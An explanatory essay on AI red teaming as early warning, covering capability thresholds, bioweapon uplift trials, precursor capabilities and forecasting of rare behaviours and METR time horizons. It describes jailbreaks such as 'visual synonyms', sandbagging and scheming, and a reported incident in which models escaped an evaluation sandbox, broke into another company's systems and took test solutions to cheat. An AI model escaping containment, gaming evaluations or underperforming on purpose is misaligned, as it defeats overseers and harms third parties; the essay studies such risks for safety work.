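# Red teaming as early warning: when a finding about an AI model should change a decision

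## Red teaming, capability thresholds and the claim that testing is for early warning

In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and probe a system to find what it can do or how it fails. The name comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the US National Security Agency, which used red teams to attack its classified systems in the 1980s, and then to cybersecurity generally. According to the paper, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in security or the military. Within a year DEF CON, a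 large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

Developers often do not foresee which abilities a general-purpose AI model will pick up during training. Some of these abilities could be dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and outside testers therefore look for dangerous abilities, usually before release.

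### Two activities under one name

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its brief *What is red teaming?* defines the practice as structured probing for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". That definition covers two quite different jobs.

One job of a red team is to attack a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, and a trick that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the image generator DALL-E. Testers got sexual images past the safeguards by using "visual synonyms", which are innocent descriptions of things that look like forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before deploying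 the system.

The other job is to search for dangerous abilities by testing what the model could do if nothing restricted it. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early case. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with the company's model, using a private interface without the monitoring that covered the public version. They started from threat models, which describe what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate it would have to be. A single alarming answer was weak evidence of danger, because doing real harm usually requires combining many correct pieces of information.

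Those experts also learned to jailbreak the model, which is one reason people confuse testing a model's safeguards with searching for its abilities. A jailbreak is the finding in a test of safeguards, but in a search for abilities it only removes an obstacle to measuring them.

Red teaming overlaps with capability evaluation, a structured test of whether and how well a model can do a given kind of task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes the two mainly by how adversarial the testing is, meaning how closely the testers imitate a particular attacker. It also divides evaluations by objective. Maximal capability evaluations measure the upper limit of a harmful ability before safeguards are added. Testers try to draw out that ability by every available means: prompts, software tools, and fine-tuning (further training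 on chosen examples). Safeguard evaluations are run after the safeguards are added and rely mostly on prompts.

In practice the looser activity tends to supply material for the stricter one. When Microsoft prepared Bing Chat, more than 20 specialists first explored the raw GPT-4 model without Microsoft's safeguards, and more than 50 then attacked the finished application in weekly rounds. The examples they collected became seeds for larger measurement datasets. The term "AI red teaming" is now used for all of this work. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a January 2026 paper on attack success rates, calls that usage overly broad, so it limits its detailed argument to jailbreaking.

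The claim that testing gives early warning rests mainly on the search for abilities, rather than the search for holes in safeguards. A hole is mostly a fact about one safeguard on one day, and the finding is out of date once the developer closes it. An ability usually remains after the patch, and if abilities also grow from one generation of models to the next, a weak version today is some evidence of a stronger version later. Findings about safeguards can still give some warning, because a long run of broken safeguards is a reason to doubt the next set. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, observes that attacks on safeguards have been succeeding less often but still succeed at a relatively high rate.

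### How testing came to be called early warning

The idea took its present form in May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They wanted tests for dangerous capabilities and tests for alignment, meaning whether the model is inclined to use such capabilities harmfully. The nine capabilities they listed include cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running.

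In the forecasting part of the proposal, the developer studies weaker models before training a large new one. These are either earlier releases or small experimental models built on the way to the new one, and they "might provide early warning signs". The developer extrapolates from them to the planned model and decides whether to go ahead. Researchers repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results are bad enough, the developer delays or pauses the run, changes the training method, or trains a smaller model. The paper also recommends tests that span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can see scores approaching a dangerous level instead of only a pass or a fail.

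The paper acknowledges that early-warning tests could fail in several ways. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, so testing small models would not reveal them. Others can go unnoticed in models already in use. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance. People may also trust a reassuring test result too much.

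Shevlane (2023) presented the work on Google DeepMind's website under the title *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, which gave the idea its label. Two months later Anthropic made the same case, using the term red teaming. It concluded from its biology project that "today's frontier models provide warning of near future risks". It judged that the help a model could give a bad actor was probably small at that point but growing fairly fast, partly because larger models had done better. It expected the danger within two to three years rather than five or more, which meant roughly between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

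Others adopted the phrase "early warning" but used it somewhat differently. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 participants and presents the test as a possible "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing. Google DeepMind (2024) suggested that a future early warning system might include methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, as well as predictions from expert forecasters.

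By March 2025, it had become routine to describe test results as early warning. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of testing across four model releases and reports "early warning" signs of rapid progress in cybersecurity and biology. In under a year, Claude models went from solving less than a quarter of a set of hacking exercises for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder public set, the share solved within five attempts rose from about 5% to about a third. Anthropic also wrote new exercises to check that the models had not just seen the answers in training. It concluded that the models were still below the level at which they would substantially raise national security risks, but were getting closer.

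A test is much harder to use as a forecast than as a tripwire. A tripwire only has to go off before the danger arrives, whereas a forecast has to give some idea of when it will arrive. A rising score shows this only if you know what score would be dangerous.

### The claim and its rivals

The early-warning claim is that a red-team finding is valuable mainly for what people can learn from it about future models and future misuse. The claim contains two inferences, one from the tested model to later models, including those of other developers, and one from an ability seen in testing to harm that someone actually does with it.

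The evidence for the second inference is often weak. This inference depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears. These exercises do not show whether anyone could use the content, and their reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. Such findings may still be warnings, but it is hard to tell what risk they indicate.

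It is also debatable whether early warning is the main purpose of testing. Shevlane and colleagues gave evaluation four uses: decisions about training, decisions about deployment, security, and transparency towards outsiders. Forecasting from weaker models belongs to the first. Ahmad and colleagues list four goals for OpenAI's external red teaming: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, bringing in expertise the company lacks, and obtaining an independent assessment that strengthens trust by reducing conflicts of interest. Forecasting later models is not among them. The paper's example of a new risk is a fault in the product being tested. Testers found that GPT-4o's speech mode would sometimes imitate the user's voice without being asked.

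The early-warning view has at least four rivals. Red teaming may instead be for finding faults to fix, testing safeguards, supporting a decision to release, or public accountability. A single exercise can serve several of these purposes, but in practice they conflict.

Which version of a model to test depends on the purpose of the test. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing a model without safeguards shows a developer its base level of risk, but that some results from early versions become useless once the system changes. People deciding on a release need tests of the finished product, while those looking for early warning need to test the raw model as soon as possible, and it may matter little to them that the product will behave better.

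If a developer fixes faults by training a model until it passes a safety test, the test stops indicating risk. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Publishing a dangerous result may help the public hold a company accountable, but it may also show others what is possible. Anthropic withheld the details of its 2023 biology findings because it considered them too sensitive.

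The most serious alternative to the early-warning claim is probably that testing is for deciding whether to release a model, because so much of it happens just before a release, when little time remains to prepare. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that an important benefit of its red team's work was to help the company "move faster, not slower", since plans and thresholds settled in advance let it proceed with confidence. On that view, a finding below the threshold serves to permit a release at least as much as to give warning.

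The early-warning claim seems to hold best when a model shows part of a dangerous ability but not yet enough to matter. Such a finding has little bearing on today's release but possibly a lot on next year's. If a model already has the whole ability, the danger is present, so deciding what to do with that model comes first.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming in AI, for all of these purposes, has narrowed to finding flaws in single models that already exist. They say it began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team challenged a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out. They want a red team to ask which of the builders' own choices and omissions might make the system fail in real use, and to ask it at seven stages of the system's life: the first idea (does this problem need AI at all?), design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They call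 this macro-level red teaming and include testing the model itself as a micro-level part of it. They add that the exercise is only for show without a process for acting on the results.

Majumdar and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to jailbreak-hunting. Early-warning testers do look ahead, which is part of what Majumdar and colleagues ask for, but they usually consider only the step from the current model to a stronger one. Harm also depends on who gets access, what tools they connect and how well institutions respond. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge this when they list factors beyond the AI system as a limit of model evaluation. However, Majumdar and colleagues give no evidence that broader red teaming catches dangers that the narrower kind misses. They argue from history and systems theory, and they accept that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI.

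### From a finding to a decision

A warning has no effect until someone acts on it, and getting from a test to an action involves four steps: a finding, an inference about the future, a threshold, and a decision. Anthropic's 2025 account contains all four. The finding was that scores had risen over a year and that, in small studies, novices planned better with the model than without it, though their plans still contained mistakes that would have led to failure. The inference was that the models were approaching a more dangerous level. The threshold was the level that requires the company's "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards. The decision, made before any model had crossed that threshold, was to invest more in those safeguards so that they would be ready in time.

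Developers now write down parts of this chain in advance. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Some developers add an alert threshold, a lower level that triggers preparation or closer testing before a model reaches the capability threshold.

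In an if-then commitment, a developer promises in advance to take a specific action if a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, the developer might promise to tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference of AI scientists, repeats a dilemma from the first *International AI Safety Report*. Precautions against an emerging risk may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to act. This dilemma is the reason to commit to a threshold early, so that developers decide how much evidence is enough before a launch date or a competitor's release can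 influence the decision.

Early-warning testing does not guarantee that the evidence will be clear when a developer has to make a decision. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers strengthened their safeguards because a model had set off an early warning alert, or because they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. As of February 2026, outsiders had no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before releasing a model.

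## What makes a finding a leading indicator

A red-team finding gives early warning only if it comes before the danger it points to. Economists sort business-cycle statistics by timing in a similar way. Permits for new housing are a leading indicator because they usually fall before a recession starts. Industrial production is a coincident indicator because it falls during the recession, and the average length of unemployment is a lagging indicator because it often keeps rising for a while after the recession ends. A leading indicator is a measurement that reliably changes before the outcome of concern, early enough for people to act on it.

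The same test result can be a leading or a coincident indicator, depending on the outcome of concern. If the concern is a model that can carry out an entire cyberattack without help, completing some stages in testing is a leading indicator, while completing all of them is a coincident one because the model already has the ability. If the concern is a real attack by criminals, completing every stage in testing may still give advance warning, as long as criminals cannot use the model yet. Reports of real attacks are lagging indicators in both cases.

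### Six conditions

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, counts an assessment as valid if it measures the capability accurately and gives reliable evidence about risk. Early warning also depends on timing, so a finding has to meet six conditions:

- The test measures the right ability. A low score can come from refusals, poor prompting or deliberate underperformance (known as sandbagging). A high score can come from answers the model saw in training.
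- The ability lies on a credible path to harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". This depends on who has the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment brings an ordinary person no closer to a bomb, because that person has no centrifuges. It might help a state that already has engineers and a civilian nuclear industry.
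- The finding appears before the harmful ability. If both turn up in the same model, there was no warning.
- The interval is long enough to act in. Someone has to confirm the finding, decide what to do and build the safeguards, all within the lead time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, careful testing of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Large trials with human participants can take months, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* points out.
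- Testers can reproduce the result, with reworded prompts and preferably with different people running the test.
- Harmless models do not produce the same result.

A finding has to be compared with what harmless models do, which is easy to forget because a frightening transcript looks just as frightening if last year's model could have produced it. The finding multiplies the odds that a model is becoming dangerous by the chance of seeing it in such a model, divided by the chance of seeing it in a harmless one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is becoming dangerous. If the finding appears in 90% of models that are becoming dangerous and 80% of harmless ones, seeing it raises the chance from 10% to about 11%. If it appears in only 10% of harmless models, the chance rises to 50%.

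Developers can make this comparison by running the same tests on the new model and on an older one they have already judged safe. The Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. It usually takes only days, because the tests are largely automated.

### Precursor capabilities

It is hard to show that one ability comes before another when nobody has yet seen the more dangerous one. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, has proposed a way to do it. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) summarises the idea, and *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) explains it more fully.

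Apollo wants testers to look for "but for" skills, the simpler skills without which the dangerous action would be impossible. These precursor capabilities form a causal chain from basic abilities to a red line, the point at which risk becomes unacceptable. Apollo illustrates the chain with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A developer that found a precursor would report it to government AI safety institutes immediately, before releasing the model. It could also add precursors to its own safety framework as finer-grained tripwires.

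If a dangerous ability requires a simpler skill, a model cannot gain the ability before the skill. The skill's absence is therefore good evidence that the model does not yet have the dangerous ability, but its presence is much weaker evidence that the model does, because the model may lack other skills that are just as necessary.

It is hard to show that a precursor is necessary for a dangerous ability, because a model might gain that ability by a route nobody thought of. Testers will often have to settle for precursors that models have usually gained first. Even a necessary precursor may give no lead time, because one large jump between models could bring both abilities at once.

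Basic precursors, such as writing working code, give the longest notice, but harmless models have them too. Precursors close to the red line distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones much better, but they leave less time to act. It therefore seems worth tracking several precursors at different distances from the red line.

### Testing one skill or the whole threat

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways of testing whether a model could contribute to a serious attack. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and severe harm. If experts think novices fail to make biological weapons because they cannot do the lab work, testers check whether novices can complete lab protocols with the model's help. A threat simulation covers a large part of the attack from end to end, with safe substitutes for the dangerous parts. For example, novices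 might attempt a core sequence of steps with and without the model, and testers compare their success rates.

A bottleneck assessment is most useful for ruling out a risk. If the model clearly lacks a skill that the attack requires, the risk is low for now. But experts can pick the wrong bottleneck. In the Forum's example, a model that is bad at devising new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models with complementary strengths, or use a tool released after the test.

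Biologists disagree about which bottleneck matters most. Jia, Bostock, Mak and four co-authors (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of lab experience. They think the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational lab skills. If they are right, a model's failure on a test of advanced lab skills could reassure people even though the easier path was still open.

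A threat simulation measures risk more directly because it does not depend on guessing the bottleneck. But it makes an attack look easier than it is, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Small samples can also understate the risk by hiding a real effect. Simulations cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model.

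Bottleneck tests give earlier warning than realistic simulations of a whole attack, because a model may clear one of several bottlenecks a generation or more before it has the dangerous ability. A model that succeeds in the simulation already has that ability, so the result is a coincident indicator. Some developers look for even earlier signs by giving partial credit on hard tasks. Simulations still help testers learn which bottleneck scores go with real help to an attacker.

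### Uplift and OpenAI's 2024 trial

Whether a model helps an attacker is a question about uplift, and uplift needs a baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* expresses it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A value of 1 means no uplift, and a value of 5 means that people do five times as well with the model. The paper recommends testing three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether the people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answers.

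The ratio U is 5 both when success rises from 1% to 5% and when it rises from 20% to 100%, though few people would find the two equally alarming. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and the paper treats that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But in a small control group, zero successes may be due to chance.

The choice of baseline also depends on the decision. A comparison with a control group that has only the internet measures what AI adds, but not what one more model adds when people can already use or download several others. Someone preparing for AI-assisted attacks in general wants the first number, while a company deciding whether to release a model may want the second.

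OpenAI published one of the first randomized trials of uplift in January 2024. It recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, and the students used the standard version.

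Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which participants had used the model.

With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. Participants with the model were no faster, and their answers were no more innovative. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. OpenAI added in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so needed no correction, the difference would have been significant.

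The trial could neither establish a worrying gain nor rule one out. It was so small that it could detect only very large effects. The correction guards against false positives, but OpenAI thought missing a real danger could be much worse. Nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous. OpenAI chose a score of 8 out of 10 as its level of concern, and on almost every task more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

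The larger gain among experts is also hard to interpret, because experts and students used different versions of the model. Some students spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. And the tasks tested access to information, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

### What later trials added

Later researchers ran larger trials and defined more clearly which result would count. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The 527 participants, who had at most limited training in the relevant science, planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only web search, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and used it to revise the plan the next day.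 Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had been used for.

The researchers decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if at least one rating improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the experts judged some of the model's instruction to be expert-level in every domain, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Expert-level instruction alone would therefore have been a poor warning sign, because it also appeared in the three domains without material uplift.

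The company added safeguards against radiological misuse, and the model then stayed below the thresholds in a retest. But all the ratings were expert judgements about plans, since nobody could ethically carry them out.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much clearer uplift in biology. They gave novices access to several leading models at once, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. These novices reached over 17% accuracy, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On most task sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices using models. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore understate what a more skilled user could get from the same models.

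The study had few participants. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, and another 47 did the coding tasks. The models gave no advantage on one of the eight task sets. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper for that set, and they suspect this removed the step the models help with most, finding the right literature.

Two trials in the same year thus reached different results on biology. The models differed, but the tasks probably matter too. Zhang and colleagues mostly asked questions with definite answers, while Gupta and colleagues had experts grade whole plans. A gain on component tasks but not on whole plans could mean that component skills come first, or that those skills matter little to an attacker. Only results from later models can distinguish these explanations.

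The evidence is weakest for physical work. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but they did not have to carry it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials that recruit only novices could miss the group in which uplift appears first.

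### Four findings tested against the conditions

Suppose a tester uses a jailbreak to get a model to list the steps for growing a pathogen, and every step is in a textbook. The result may be reproducible, but it tests the model's safeguards rather than its ability, and it removes no obstacle to causing harm. OpenAI found during its trial that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips for biological threats were already "just a quick internet search away". Older and weaker models could probably list the same steps, so the result also doesn't distinguish this model from harmless ones.

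Getting past safeguards is also too common to tell models apart. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of the participants with model access showed no sign of difficulty doing this. The result would be a leading indicator if the model had combined scattered public facts into a plan that the user could not have put together alone. The finding would then be the model's planning, which testers could measure against a control group.

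A model might break into a test system only once in a hundred attempts. If the testers confirm that the break-in was real and did not depend on a flaw in the test, the finding measures hacking ability, which can lead directly to harm.

A rare success is harder to reproduce. If the true success rate is 1% and attempts are independent, a second batch of a hundred will contain no successes about 37% of the time. A failed repeat is therefore weak evidence against the finding, and testers need many more attempts. They should also give an older, harmless model the same number of attempts, because it might also succeed once by luck.

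Whether the exploit is a leading indicator depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If a program can retry easily and unnoticed, 300 attempts with a 1% success rate give about a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker then already has the ability, so the finding is a coincident indicator. If each failure alerts the defenders, a 1% success rate is of little use today but may well be an early sign of a higher rate. Statistical methods can extrapolate from such rare successes.

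The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that by 2025 a leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it. In their own study, novices averaged 5% on the test with the internet alone and 28% with models. Experts without models averaged 22%.

The score validly measures knowledge of how to troubleshoot experiments. A credible path to harm includes both that knowledge and hands-on work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant effect of model access on whether novices completed a laboratory workflow. So the high score came before any demonstrated ability to get novices through the lab work.

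Nobody knows how long the interval is. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models in that trial made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so the gap between written answers and lab results may be closing. The comparison with harmless models is also a weak point, because once many models score above the experts, a new expert-level score adds little information. The test is more useful for ruling danger out. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural threshold for that, since novices who do far worse than experts even with a model's help have probably not overcome the bottleneck.

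If a benchmark's answers were in a model's training data, a steep rise in its score may reflect memorization. In that case the rise isn't a leading indicator, even if it meets every other condition, because a harmless model with the same training data would show the same rise. Leaks are a practical problem. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early.

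Testers should check the result before raising an alarm or dismissing it. They can write new questions of the same difficulty, as Anthropic did for its hacking exercises. If the rise disappears on the new questions, the finding no longer serves as a warning. If the rise persists, the finding is again a candidate leading indicator, and testers can go on to the remaining conditions.

A model can also obtain the answers during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models took test solutions that helped them cheat. A score obtained that way doesn't show how well a model can do the tasks in the test. The break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, but it came too late to be a leading indicator because the damage happened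 during the test.

### Whether an anecdote can forecast

Sceptics object that a red-team anecdote proves only that something is possible. Gupta and colleagues similarly value red teaming for its "existence proofs of dangerous capabilities" but say that by itself it gives no stable basis for judging whether a model systematically helps people do harm.

The objection is right that one success does not show how often a model would succeed or when a stronger one will arrive. The number of anecdotes also depends on how hard people look. A company that doubles its red team will probably collect more alarming transcripts even if its models stay the same, so a rising count does not show that models are becoming more capable.

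But some decisions depend only on whether a model can do something. If a developer justifies releasing a model by claiming it cannot do a certain thing, one verified instance of the model doing it is enough to refute that claim, without any forecast. The developer then needs a different argument, such as that its safeguards are strong.

An anecdote can also become the start of a forecast if testers turn it into a fixed task, with a set number of attempts and a clear standard of success, and give that task to older models as well as each new one. Anthropic's 2023 prediction about biology rested partly on a similar comparison between smaller and larger models. If earlier models fail the task under equal effort and the newest succeeds, testers have learned something about the order in which abilities appear and have a measurement they can repeat on the next model. If the earlier models also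 succeed, the anecdote was not a warning about the new one.

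## Forecasting from rare successes and score trends

Once testers can repeat a measurement, they can use it to forecast how the tested model will behave over many more attempts, what later models will be able to do, or how likely real harm is. Forecasts about the tested model need the fewest assumptions, and forecasts about harm need the most.

### From a few attempts to many

Suppose a model succeeds at something with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

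P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each attempt has a small probability p of success, an attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success and about 3/p for a 95% chance. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 attempts will probably not show up in a test of 100, but it will almost certainly show up once people have used the model millions of times.

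The formula is wrong if p differs from task to task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was roughly one half, and with p = 0.5 the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success within ten attempts. But on the tasks where GPT-5 always failed, ten attempts would probably have been no better than one.

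Prompts differ in the same way. If prompt i has success rate p_i, the chance that at least one of n prompts works is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). Much of that risk often comes from a few unusually effective prompts, which a small test is unlikely to include.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate how effective those missing prompts would be. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. The method has four steps:

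1. Collect a sample of prompts of the kind that users or attackers will send, for example 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. Measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. Testers can sample many answers to the same prompt. For one specific harmful text, they can instead calculate the chance directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word. This works even when the chance is far too small to observe by sampling.
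3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep only the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare they are in the sample (1 in 100, 1 in 1,000), and extend the line to rarer prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight.

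As an invented example of extending the line, suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the tenth best works once in 10^8 tries and the best works once in 10^4. A tenfold increase in rarity has halved the exponent, from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 prompts will work once in 10^2 tries, and the best of 100,000 will work once in 10. An ordinary test would not have shown any of the original 1,000 prompts to be dangerous.

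Jones and colleagues tried this on 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used only 900 prompts to forecast the most effective of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, including tests of only 100 prompts, the share was 72%. The average error over that range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are the worse kind of error for safety. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

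Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword specific to the substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. However, the presence of a keyword is only a rough sign that an answer would help someone.

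The method extrapolates by up to a factor of 1,000, for instance from hundreds of prompts to hundreds of thousands, but real models receive billions. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at larger numbers of prompts, but they lacked the resources to test this. They also assumed that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts, which is not true when attackers adapt to the model.

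This forecast gives a developer who is about to release a model early warning of failures. But it only covers heavier use of that model and doesn't predict how the next model will behave.

### From past models to future ones

To forecast later models, researchers need a measure they can apply to many generations. The best known is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

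METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

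The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so it can be extrapolated with a starting value H₀ and a doubling time d:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast depends heavily on d, which has changed. METR (2026) originally found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but the current figure is about four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit for models since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

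Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Over the following 13 months, the horizon would grow to about 18 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 42 hours if it doubled every 129 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes making almost the same forecast in January 2026, predicting a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

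The older, seven-month trend also does badly on a longer check. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Extrapolating from there to May 2026, the seven-month trend gives about 5.5 hours and the 129-day trend about 10. But that month METR placed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview above 16 hours. METR had changed its tasks in between, and comparing two single models is a noisy way to test a trend, but it is clear enough that growth, while still exponential, was faster than people had been extrapolating.

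### Where the measurement ran out

Mythos Preview's time horizon was above 16 hours, but nobody knows by how much. When METR added the model, it posted a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, its horizon is somewhere beyond the longest ones, and the fitted curve depends on a handful of results.

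The uncertainty was already large before that. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Before METR tested Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), an independent forecast, predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours from the model's scores on other benchmarks. Although the prediction looks accurate, we can't use METR's result to judge how good the method was, because true horizons of 17 and 60 hours would both have been above the ceiling of what METR could measure.

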